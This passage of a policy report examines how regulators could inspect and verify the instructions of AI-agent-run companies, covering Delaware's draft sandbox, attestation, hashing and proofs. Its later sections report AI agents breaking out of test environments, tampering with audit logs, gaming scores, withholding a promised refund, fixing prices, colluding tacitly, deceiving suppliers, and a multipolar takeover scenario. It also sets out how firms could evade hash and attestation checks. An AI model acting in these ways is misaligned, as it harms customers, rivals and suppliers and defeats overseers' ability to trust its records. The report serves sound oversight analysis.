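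Patibanda-Sanchez denies that the aim is to shield anyone from liability and says the state is trying to define who bears it. But the draft's main author, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, that the liability shield is the reason a company would join. He compared it to the protection that any limited liability company gives its owners. The draft goes a little further by also protecting the owner of an adequately capitalised AIC from the claim that the company was merely her instrument, unless she uses it for fraud or wilful lawbreaking. Asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz chuckled and said "fair enough", but added that he didn't think a company would do it in practice.

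Supporters of the sandbox hardly use one good argument for it, which is that it would give officials a right to read a participating firm's instructions. Nay has argued since 2023 that nothing in several states' laws clearly stops an AI agent from running an ordinary company. If he is right, such a firm could open tomorrow and no official would have a general right to read its prompts. But legislators could create that right without a new shield, by imposing the same duties on any company that lets agents run it. As drafted, the proposal lets the state obtain instructions only from firms that volunteer, and an owner with something to hide can register an ordinary limited liability company instead.

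Delaware would also gain revenue from AICs, each of which would pay $1,000 a year in tax. The state already collects more than $2 billion a year from the companies registered there, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit". In late October 2026 James Comer, the Republican who chairs the US House oversight committee, asked the governor for all documents on the project. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports that Comer's letter raised the possibility of regulatory capture, in which hidden interests use the rules to lock out competitors. Delaware had paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September. Three days after the letter, Meyer pointed out that Comer was a sitting congressman with an election five days away.

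Griffith says her subcommittee worked separately from the Secretary of State and was not looking for vendors. But the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that the subcommittee had heard about a possible structure from a group the Secretary had formed, and would refine those ideas into draft legislation. The official who would run the sandbox therefore also helped to design it, and expects it to bring in money, though this falls well short of capture.

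The safety worry became more pressing after agents at several AI companies broke out of their test environments in 2026. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, replied that a technical sandbox is like a firewall and a regulatory sandbox is like a fire code, and nobody scraps the fire code when a fire gets through a wall. His distinction is sound, but an inspector under the regulatory sandbox would rely largely on records that the agents write and sign. Fasken raises the same problem, citing reports of agents that manipulated audit logs.

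The bill was still a draft at the end of November 2026. In late October the AI Commission had questions about it and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature, which returns in January 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax and fees, it needs a three-fifths vote in each house. If it passes, it would expire after 36 months unless legislators extend it.

### Regimes that demand more

China already makes some companies file information about their algorithms. Rules in force since March 2022 apply to recommendation services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Within 10 working days of launching, a provider must tell the Cyberspace Administration of China what type of algorithm it uses and where, and submit its own assessment of the algorithm's safety. The public sees only a short description. The rules cover sorting, dispatching and decision-making algorithms as well as news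 feeds. The first list of filings, published in August 2022, included food delivery. A wholesale grocer might fall outside the rules because its orders do little to shape public opinion.

A Chinese provider must also update its filing within 10 working days of a change. Delaware's draft does not require an update when the agent changes. If the example firm had to report every new instruction, the regulator would receive more filings than it could review. A duty to report only changes to the top-level goal, the model version or the main constraints would produce a handful of filings a year.

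American insurance regulators examine each model in more detail. Insurers file their prices with the states, and in some states they need approval before using them. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which the state regulators coordinate, has published a guide called *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*. Under the guide, a reviewer should obtain the data behind a pricing model, its variables and their weights, statistical test results, and a rational explanation of why each variable should predict claims.

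The reviewer can often check the result by hand. Suppose a car policy starts at $500, and the model multiplies this by 1.20 for a young driver and by 0.90 for three years without a claim. The price should be $500 × 1.20 × 0.90 = $540, so a bill for $600 means the insurer is using something it didn't file. The reviewer can't do the same with a buying agent's prompt. "Get the best price you can without damaging the relationship" fits a wide range of offers, so even with a complete filing, the reviewer couldn't work out what the agent should have paid.

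The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to record an objective. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which most agents run on. Their developers must keep technical documentation that includes what the model "is designed to optimise for". That duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents. If they are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

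These powers apply to the developer. The Commission could ask the company that trained the example firm's model what it trained the model to do, but the answer would not show what the grocer's owners had told the model to do. Delaware could use its powers to learn what the owners told the model, but not what the developer trained it to do.

### How much of the system an inspector can see

An auditor may see documents about an AI system without having access to the system itself. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024), the standard reference, distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's weights and internal workings. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities the model assigned to words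 it didn't choose. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how people built and use the system: documentation, code, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor limited to black-box access has to guess which inputs will expose a fault. An auditor with the weights can search for faults systematically by calculating how a small change to an input would change the output. The auditor can also retrain a copy of the model to see whether an unwanted ability comes back easily. Developers fear that an outsider with the weights could leak or steal them. Casper and colleagues answer that a developer can let auditors run their own tools on the model while it stays on the developer's machines.

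For the example firm, the prompts, permissions and messages are all outside-the-box information. Delaware's power over records is strong for this kind of access but does not expressly cover the others. The administrator could read the instruction to treat suppliers fairly in a buying agent's prompt, but the draft gives her no express right to send that agent a fake complaint and see what it does. The committee could add that right as a condition of admission.

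*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) distinguishes an evaluator's access to the model from the information the evaluator receives, and treats time as a third requirement. An evaluator with full access but too little time can still miss a fault. By that standard, Delaware's 10 business days would be a severe limit, even if the firm handed over everything on the first day.

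### Trade secrets

Firms have good reasons to keep instructions secret. Suppose the example firm's buying agents pay $1.90 for a unit of milk but may go up to $2.10. If a large supplier learned of that ceiling, it could ask for the extra 20 cents. On 100,000 units a day, paying it would cost the firm another $20,000 a day.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, met this objection when it tried to obtain the code of automated traders. In 2015 it proposed Regulation AT, which would have required trading firms to keep their source code and open it to the CFTC and the Justice Department without a subpoena, a formal demand that the recipient can contest before handing anything over. Firms said the code was their most valuable secret and that the government might not be able to protect it. Christopher Giancarlo, then a commissioner, objected that the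 proposal took away their chance to challenge a demand in advance.

In 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise under which its staff would need either a subpoena or a vote of the commissioners to obtain the code. Giancarlo still dissented, arguing that a vote by the agency seeking the code was no substitute for a chance to contest the demand. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposal and moved to general principles that require exchanges to guard against disruption from electronic trading.

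The CFTC could still subpoena trading code, and much of the fight was over routine access without a subpoena. An agency investigating last month's crash can often wait for a subpoena, but waiting is harder for one trying to stop the example firm, because the firm's agents keep trading while lawyers argue over the subpoena.

Delaware's draft avoids the dispute by making consent to audits a condition of entry. That works for a voluntary trial, but if the state later imposed the same duty on existing companies, it would probably face the traders' objections again.

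The draft also keeps the firm's records from the public, though it allows officials to share them with other state agencies, federal agencies and foreign regulators that supervise the firm. It exempts the officials from liability for disclosing the records, which won't reassure a firm worried about leaks. Officials could lower the risk by reading the most sensitive instructions on the firm's premises. They could also accept a copy that shows the rule about which suppliers to drop but blacks out the price ceilings, and ask for those figures only when a case depends on them.

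### What the firm cannot hand over

Even if the example firm cooperated fully, it couldn't give the regulator everything if it rents its model from an outside developer. The firm has its prompts, permissions and logs, but not the weights, the training data, the developer's unpublished rules or the results of the developer's own tests. When its owner summarises the agent's "training" for the operating agreement, she can do little more than copy what the developer has published.

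The draft deals with this only as a matter of liability. It presumes that an AIC knows any fact that its agent holds or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". A court could therefore treat the firm as having known something that no person there could have told the regulator. Fasken thinks it is unclear how this presumption would work in practice. However courts apply it, the presumption would not give the regulator any documents. The administrator may seek records from the sandbox participant, but the developer is not a participant.

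Insurance regulators have had this problem for years, because many insurers buy scores and models from specialist companies. One solution is for the seller to file its model confidentially with the regulator, without passing it through the insurer. Under the insurance commissioners' model bulletin on AI, adopted in December 2023, insurers should instead seek contract terms that give them audit rights and require the supplier to cooperate with regulators' inquiries.

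Delaware's committee could borrow either method, since it is allowed to attach conditions to an approval. It could admit the example firm only if the model's developer agreed to answer the administrator's questions and to report new versions before the firm switched to them. A large developer might refuse to do this for one grocer, but it would have less reason to refuse if it had already prepared much of the same documentation for the European Commission.

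Some of what the regulator wants may not be in the developer's files either: Anthropic could only infer why Claudius kept giving discounts.

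## Confirming that the disclosed instructions are the ones in use

Suppose the example firm gives the regulator a complete and truthful copy of its instructions at 9 a.m. If owners and lead agents rewrite each agent's instructions once a month on average (an invented rate), about 333 of the 10,000 sets change every day. By noon, about 40 agents would be following instructions the regulator has never seen.

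The model can change too, perhaps without the firm knowing. The example firm rents its model, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) warns that a provider may quietly serve a smaller model than the one it advertises, or one whose weights it has rounded more coarsely to save computing power. An owner can also switch models, which the Delaware General Assembly's draft would allow without a new filing.

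The regulator has to confirm that the firm is using the model, standing instructions (those that stay in force from one task to the next), permissions and tools it declared. Checking only the text of the instructions isn't enough, because a buying agent with an unchanged prompt becomes much more dangerous if someone raises its spending limit from $5,000 to $5 million.

### How Nevada checks gambling machines

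Nevada runs a version of this check on slot machines, whose owners have an obvious motive to tamper with them. The state had 149,367 slot machines in June 2025, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Board Informational Report* (2026).

Under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026), a casino can't offer a machine to the public until the state has approved it or ordered a field test. The manufacturer must confirm under penalty of perjury that the Board's explanation of how the machine works is correct, and the Board may take apart up to two working models. The 2020 version also required manufacturers to submit the source code of programs written specifically for gambling machines. After approval, only a licensed manufacturer may modify the machine, normally with prior written permission. The rule covers any software that helps decide whether a bet wins, but mostly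 leaves out artwork and sound.

The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) require machines on the casino floor to check their programs against the approved versions whenever someone turns them on, resets them or opens their doors, and to block any program that fails. Inspectors can also demand a check at any time. Where games run from a central server, the server must repeat the check at least every 24 hours, and nobody can get administrator access without a second person taking part.

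Because the machines check themselves, the Board needs few specialists. Its technology division has six engineers, four auditors and five technicians, who review about 2,000 new and modified products a year and inspect every licensed location at least once every three years. In the 1990s one of the Board's engineers got around the checks by tampering with the inspectors' testing equipment.

The system suits slot machines because their programs are small and fixed. A manufacturer has to show mathematically what share of bets a machine will pay back over time, and that share must be at least 75%. The machine may not change how it works in response to what it has won, and it may not connect directly to the internet. An engineer who has the approved program can therefore work out the machine's odds. The example firm's agents react to their results all day and read email from strangers, so she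 could predict much less of their behavior from the approved files.

### Matching files with a hash

Nevada's checks depend on a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a string of 256 bits. Finding two files with the same string would take around 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

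The regulator hashes the approved files and keeps the results. An inspector later hashes the files on the firm's machines and compares the two sets of hashes. This takes little computing time, even for model weights. A model with 32 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 64 gigabytes. A computer that hashes one gigabyte a second can process that in about a minute.

Nevada's on-demand check still uses SHA-1, an older hashing method. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a new regime should start with a newer method.

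A hash can also protect trade secrets, since the regulator can keep the hash while the text stays at the firm. But anyone with the hash can guess a short secret. If a file contained only a price ceiling between $0.01 and $10.00, they could hash each of the 1,000 possible prices until one matched. The firm can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

A matching hash shows that the firm has the approved file, but not that its agents use it. The firm could keep the approved prompt in one folder and run its agents on a different prompt stored in another.

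### Checking what a machine is running

Attestation is meant to let the regulator confirm that the firm is running the instructions it disclosed. A processor with this feature hashes the software as it loads. The regulator sends the processor a random number, and the processor signs the number and the hash together with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The regulator then checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and looks for the hash on its list of approved software. The random number stops the firm from replaying an old answer. Some Intel and AMD server processors can do this, as can some Nvidia chips that run AI models. Attestation takes little computing because the chip can sign once per session instead of once per decision.

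If the firm rents its model, the evidence about the weights would have to come from the developer's servers. The developer would also have to tell the regulator which hash belongs to which named version, since the firm may see only the name.

Attestation is reliable only if the chip's key stays secret. In 2025, university researchers extracted such keys from current Intel and AMD servers with cheap equipment attached to the memory. An owner with physical access to the firm's servers could try the same attack, so an independent company should host them.

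Attestation also covers only the machines that someone asks about, so a firm could show the regulator an approved server while another one placed the orders. The firm's bank could help by refusing any payment not signed by an approved machine. The bank could also confirm each agent's spending limit, which would give the regulator evidence about permissions from a source other than the firm.

### Proving where an answer came from

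A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a given answer, without relying on a secure chip. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash and prevents the developer from swapping in different weights later. With each answer, the computer running the model produces a proof that those weights produce this output from this input. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights.

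Such proofs are practical only because checking a calculation can take far less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Repeating the calculation directly takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications of individual numbers. A checker can instead choose a column r of random numbers and test whether A(Br) = Cr. That takes 3 × 4,096², or about 50 million, multiplications, nearly 1,400 times fewer. If C is wrong and each number in r is picked at random from a billion possible values, the chance of missing the error is at most one in a billion.

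*Sable* (2026) uses a related technique called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a very long sum, step by step, to a claim about a single value. On one graphics card, it proved the computations of Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model with about 32 billion weights. Once the software had been prepared, a proof covering about 4,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process) took 92 seconds. The first proof took 1,530 seconds because it included that preparation. Neither figure includes the one-time commitment to the weights. One ordinary processor core is enough to check a proof.

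But the zero-knowledge part of *Sable* doesn't exist yet, so its proofs aren't guaranteed to hide the model's weights. That hardly matters for a model anyone can download, but the developer of a commercial model would probably object. Leading commercial models are also likely to be much larger.

*NanoZK* (2026) projects that a proof of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would take about two minutes, but it measured only much smaller pieces. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers proofs of how a developer trained a model, found that its protocol ran up to 70 times slower when other users were busy on the same hardware. It also notes that a developer computes the commitment to released weights once and can reuse it in later audits.

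If each of the example firm's million daily decisions took as much computation to prove as *Sable*'s 4,000 tokens, the proofs would need about 1,065 graphics cards running around the clock. The regulator would do better to check a random sample, and one card could prove about 940 decisions a day. If the firm secretly used another model for 1% of its decisions, a sample of 940 would almost certainly include at least one of them. If it did so for only 100 decisions a day, the chance of including at least one would be about 9% on a given day and 94% over 30 days.

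The sample works only if the firm can't predict which decisions the regulator will pick. The regulator should also draw it from orders that suppliers and banks report. Otherwise the firm could leave out the other model's orders, or run the approved model just to produce proofs and ignore its answers.

For now, rerunning a sample of the agent's work would take less computation than proving that the approved model produced it. An auditor feeds the stored input to a trusted copy of the approved model and compares the result with what the firm's agent produced. The firm would have to store the random choices the model made, and the auditor would have to allow for small rounding differences between machines. The auditor also needs access to the model, which again depends on the developer's cooperation.

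### Which changes need fresh approval

All these methods compare the firm with an approved version, so someone has to approve the new version whenever the firm changes. Nevada's procedure would be impractical for every edited prompt. Manufacturers there pay $1,800 per component for the first four hours of reviewing a modification, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026). At 333 changes a day, the example firm would owe about $600,000 daily, which adds up to more than twice its capital every year. In about six days, it would file as many changes as the Board's staff review in a year.

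The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a similar problem with medical devices whose makers wanted to keep retraining the AI inside them. Under a 2022 law, a maker can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one.

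The example firm could submit such a plan, which might let owners set a buying agent's spending limit anywhere between $1,000 and $20,000 and reword its prompt, as long as the new version handles 500 stored test cases correctly, including some fake recall notices. Because 50 small changes can each pass but together produce a different business, the firm should compare each version with the one the regulator originally approved as well as with the previous one.

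A new model should fall outside the plan because it may have different learned objectives, so the old test results may no longer hold. The firm may not be able to wait long for approval if the developer is about to withdraw the old version, which is another reason to have developers report new versions early.

Nevada has introduced faster ways to update online gambling systems. A manufacturer can release updates that change regulated files but have no regulatory effect as soon as it has notified the Board. Minor changes to regulated functions must wait for an approval letter. In both cases, the manufacturer must then make a full submission, with a private laboratory's certificate, within 180 days. Emergency fixes for cheating or malfunctions need the chair's approval first, and the manufacturer then has 15 days to send them to a laboratory.

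The fast route relies on the manufacturer to classify its own update correctly, at least until the laboratory reviews it. An AI-run firm would face the same temptation that German banks faced when their own risk models set their capital requirements. The example firm makes 180 million decisions in 180 days, so the outside check should follow within days.

### What a hash leaves out

An agent's behaviour also depends on text that nobody could approve in advance: its memory, the documents it looks up, and the messages it gets from other agents. Reed and colleagues describe "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's accumulated interactions change how it operates. This can happen while the weights and the prompt stay the same.

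A matching file may be weak evidence that the instructions are in use. For example, a daily hash of the attendance policy in Luna's memory could have matched every time while Luna failed to apply the policy.

Tools have a similar weakness. A buying agent may get its milk prices from an outside service that keeps the same name and address while the company behind it changes how it calculates the prices. Hashing the agent's list of tools would not detect that change.

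The firm can also hash memory and messages, but there is no approved version to compare them with. If the firm sends the hashes to the regulator every hour, an inspector who reads the messages a month later can still tell whether anyone has changed them since the regulator received their hashes, though not whether they were accurate to begin with.

Nevada's rules require more than approved software when the software alone doesn't determine the result. For games that involve skill, the machine must compare its actual payback with the theoretical figure after every 10,000 games. If the two differ by more than 4% three times in a row, the machine must stop. The example firm has no theoretical figure for decisions such as how often to drop a small dairy, so a regulator would have to derive one from the firm's past or from other distributors.

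### Sorting the example firm's instructions

The firm can reduce the number of approvals by separating fixed instructions from details that change. Its 10,000 agents might do only 40 kinds of job, each with its own standing prompt. Details such as today's prices would go in a separate file. The contents and rates of change in the table are invented.

| Part of the firm | How often it changes | What happens before a change | How the regulator checks it |
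|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Twice a year | Fresh approval | Attestation from the developer's servers, rerun samples |
| Top-level goal | Almost never | Notice to the regulator | Hash |
| Software block on recalled batches | Twice a year | Fresh approval | Hash, attestation, fake recall notices |
| Tools and payment powers | Monthly | Approval for any new power, otherwise notice | Attestation, confirmation from the bank |
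| 40 standing prompts | Monthly | Tests under the change plan; approval if outside it | Hash, attestation |
| Prices, stock and supplier lists | Daily | Nothing, within the plan's limits | Dated hash, later inspection |
| Memory and messages between agents | Constantly | Nothing | Dated hash, later inspection |

If each standing prompt changed once a month, the firm would make 480 changes a year. Even if every change needed a four-hour review, the reviews would take 1,920 hours, about a year's work for one full-time reviewer, and cost $864,000 at Nevada's rate. The change plan should reduce both the hours and the cost considerably.

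Separating the files creates a new risk, because an owner or a lead agent could move an important instruction into the part that needs no approval. Software can prevent some of this by restricting the daily file to numbers and product codes. It can't restrict messages between agents in the same way, because agents need free text to deal with anything unexpected. An instruction such as "Stop ordering from this dairy" could be sent in one of those messages without changing the hash of any approved file.

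## Reading the instructions: how far they predict what the firm will do

Suppose the regulator has every instruction in the example firm and has confirmed that the agents are using them. A cattle disease then cuts the supply of milk by 40%, and an inspector consults the instructions to find out what the firm will charge for milk the next day.

The firm normally buys 100,000 units of milk a day at $1.90 each and sells them to shops at $2.40. (All the figures in this example are invented.) It can now get only 60,000. If it keeps its price and gives every shop 60% of its usual order, it earns 60,000 × $0.50 = $30,000 a day. If the shops will pay $3.40 for those 60,000 units, it earns $90,000 a day. Over a 30-day shortage, the higher price brings in an extra $1.8 million.

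### What the goal leaves open

The firm's top-level goal is to maximise long-run profit within the law. Raising the price of milk to $3.40 would anger some shops enough to leave. The firm earns $18.25 million on milk in a normal year. Suppose the price rise costs it 5% of that business. If those shops come back after a year, the firm loses about $0.9 million, and raising the price still pays. If they stay away for five years, it loses about $4.6 million, and raising the price was a mistake. The goal doesn't define the long run, and nobody knows how long the shops would stay away, so the agents have to guess.

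The agents also have to decide how much risk to take. As Reed and colleagues point out, an agent from an outside developer may tolerate particular risks much more or less than its user does, and the user can't easily detect or correct the difference. A cautious agent would hold the price at $2.40 and a bold one would try $3.40, though both could cite the same goal.

"Within the law" still allows the firm to make very different choices. Many US states limit price rises on essential goods, but usually only after an official has declared an emergency. Until then, either price is probably lawful. The firm could probably also send all the milk to three supermarket chains and none to corner shops, as long as it breaks no contract.

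Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties should do in every situation, and nearly all contracts are incomplete. In 2019 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield likened the goals people give AI systems to such contracts. Human employees fill the gaps with custom, law and a sense of what the boss would want, while an AI agent fills them with whatever it learned in training, which an inspector can't find by reading the agent's instructions.

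### Targets that agents can meet the wrong way

Further down the firm, the instructions are more specific. Suppose a lead agent has told the delivery agents to keep late deliveries to a minimum. On Tuesday 1,000 orders come in, and the firm can fill only 600 on time. If the delivery agents accept them all, 400 will be late. They could instead cancel 400, and the lead agent would see no late deliveries even though 400 shops got no milk.

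Late deliveries are a proxy target, a measure that stands in for something harder to measure, in this case good service. AI researchers have collected many examples of systems that did well on a proxy target without achieving its purpose. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, it scored about 20% more than human players.

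Profit can be a proxy too. In Andon Labs' simulation Vending-Bench, a model manages a vending machine for a year. The current version includes customers who demand refunds, but the only score is the money in the bank at the end, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. A refund therefore costs the model money and earns it nothing, unless it brings the customer back. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, but then decided not to pay it because "every dollar matters", according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

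### Constraints that conflict

Constraints are meant to prevent this sort of thing, but they can conflict. The example firm's buying agents can't pay more than $2.10 for milk, and its sales agents might have orders to honour every contract. Both rules are easy to follow in an ordinary week. But if the firm has promised contract customers 80,000 units a day, and the only milk available beyond its 60,000 units costs $2.30, it has to break one of the rules. An inspector who approved both in a quiet month had no reason to ask which one the firm would break.

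With 20 constraints there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs that might conflict. Nobody will write down an answer for each pair, but the owners could settle all 190 by ranking the constraints from most to least important. The regulator should ask for that ranking, since it takes the owners little effort and makes the instructions easier to interpret. A strict ranking can still give bad answers; for example, if the price ceiling ranked first, the firm would leave a hospital without milk to save 20 cents a unit.

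Even a perfect ranking affects what the firm does only if the agents follow it, and a learned objective can outweigh the written instructions. The example firm's model tends to agree with whoever is asking. During the shortage, the shops that send the most insistent emails might get the milk, even though no instruction gives them priority and the firm earns nothing extra from it.

### How a change of wording raised prices

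The inspector can at least ask how much the wording of the instructions affects what the firm does. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) measured this for prices in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They simulated a market with two firms, each with its prices set by a separate GPT-4 agent. In each of 300 rounds, each agent set a price, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could leave notes for themselves but not communicate with each other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars.

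Each unit cost $1 to make. The competitive price was $1.47, meaning that if both firms charged it, neither could earn more by changing its own price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge $1.92. Each firm earned about 22 per round at the competitive price and about 34 at the monopoly price. The monopoly price is hard to sustain because each firm can earn more by undercutting the other. Under the study's demand formula, a firm that drops to $1.65 while its rival stays at $1.92 earns about 41, and the rival's profit falls to about 20. If each firm expects the other to respond to a price cut with its own, both may keep their prices high without agreeing to.

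Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. Both told the agent to explore different pricing strategies. One repeated that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged riskier experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices ended up above the competitive level under both versions. They averaged $1.69 under the version that mentioned lower prices. Under the version that repeated the profit goal, they were substantially higher, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and the firms' profits came close to a monopolist's.

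An inspector who read the two versions side by side would probably have passed both. The remark about lower prices gave the agents no new information, though she might have thought it did. Agents with the other version answered yes all 20 times that Fish and colleagues asked whether a lower price would sell more. The extra words changed what the agents focused on. Agents whose instructions only repeated the profit goal wrote more about avoiding price wars and responded more strongly when the rival changed its price.

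To test whether these written thoughts affected the prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 4 cents on average. A sentence about undercutting the rival lowered it by about the same amount. The swap also erased the agent's other notes, which may account for part of each change, but it can't explain why the changes went in opposite directions.

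Rewording the agents' instructions to lower prices had unexpected results. Economic theory predicts that firms which care less about the future will find it harder to keep prices high, so Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer profit sooner rather than later. The average price hardly moved, from $1.689 to $1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars more often. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), which used other models and a different set-up, found that short-sighted agents did price well below patient ones. It also found that an explicit instruction not to collude pushed prices down to between $1.03 and $1.05, almost to cost. A grocer that sold everything at cost couldn't pay for its lorries. Wording clearly has an effect, but nobody could have told from reading the instructions how large it would be, or in one case whether there would be one.

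The effect also depends on the rival's instructions. When Fish and colleagues paired agents given different versions of the instructions, the agent with the repeated profit goal charged less than it had against a copy of itself, and the rival, whose instructions mentioned undercutting, earned more. An inspector who read the example firm's file therefore couldn't predict its milk price well without also knowing how other distributors had instructed their agents.

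### Newer models in the same market

GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-4, also set prices well above the competitive level when Fish and colleagues reran the experiment in February 2026. They used the version that repeated the profit goal. The average price was $1.79 and the median was $1.72, compared with a competitive price of $1.47. A separate study by the same group found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

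Researchers have found related behaviour in other markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which profit-seeking agents that could each sell several products divided them up without exchanging messages. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in markets with two and three firms. The model whose explanations best matched the structure of its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level. Asking for the agents' reasoning as well as their instructions would therefore not have solved the inspector's problem.

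Asking the model directly would not help either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the answer was no. A shopkeeper who asked in good faith and believed that answer could still end up charging too much.

All of these markets are much simpler than the grocery trade. The main experiment had two sellers, one product each and no new competitors. High prices might be harder to maintain among ten rivals with different costs. But even if the experiments don't predict real prices, they bear on the inspector's question because they show that two sets of instructions can look equally innocent and lead to different prices. That could just as well happen in a more complicated market.

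The words "within the law" would not have prevented any of this. American and European competition law forbids agreements to fix prices, but firms usually break no law if, without any agreement or contact, each keeps its prices high because it expects the others to do the same. Where the law applies, the inspector also needs to know the type of penalty. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed fine stays the same however large or long-lasting the overcharge is, while damages grow with the harm.

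### Price deals in a simulated shop

If agents can write to each other, they don't have to rely on hints. In the Arena version of Vending-Bench, several models run machines at the same location and can exchange emails. Each model's prompt includes the instruction to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after a year. This goes further than a plain profit goal and is much more permissive than the example firm's goal, which at least mentions the law. The table shows the results of four rounds of tests in 2026, which should be read with that difference in mind.

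| Reported | Models | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 and rivals | Opus 4.6 fixed the price of bottled water with a rival |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed them, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 never did |
| August | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined one in all six games |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

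In the August games, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the cut. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified. *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* describes this episode and reports that Opus 5 broke 11 of its own deals over the six games. Such cheating gives little reason to trust the members of a cartel, but a cartel whose members cheat this much harms shoppers less than one that holds.

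*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that in June, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". This matters for any firm whose goal contains the words "within the law", because the model could state the rule and still redescribed the conduct so that the rule seemed not to apply. However, it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to get it to.

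In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The difference is only suggestive, because with so few runs a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to form cartels. The models also knew that they were in a simulation, and Fable 5 sometimes used this as an excuse. They may behave better when real customers are paying, or they may not reliably distinguish a simulation from real business.

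By September the price deals had disappeared, at least in the four games Andon Labs played. But its report, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), shows that all three new models deceived their suppliers instead. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. In every round the goal was to end the year with as much money as possible. An inspector who knew only that goal could have guessed that some models would cheat, but not whether they would cheat customers, rivals or suppliers. To predict that, she would need to know the model and have seen it at work.

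### When every firm's file looks harmless

The pricing experiments are a small example of a more general worry that firms with acceptable objectives can do harm together. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) illustrated this worry in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* with a story about a "production web". Companies adopt AI tools that advise managers, and the tools work so well that they gradually replace the managers. Companies that automate less fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until together they can operate without any input from human-run businesses.

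Each company's objective could loosely be called maximising production in its own industry, but its "true objectives" are opaque networks of parameters that training shaped in the early days. Goods become plentiful and cheap, so nobody can show a court that consumers have been harmed. By the time people realise that the companies are not serving them, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need to live.

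In one version of the story, regulators much like the ones in this report require the companies to file detailed reports on their spending, how it relates to their business objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. Other countries then use looser rules to attract the companies, and the strict countries have to relax theirs or lose importance. Critch argues that the outcome doesn't depend on which company or country takes which step. Competition rewards whoever removes the next human from the process, so if a regulator corrects one firm, another can take the same step.

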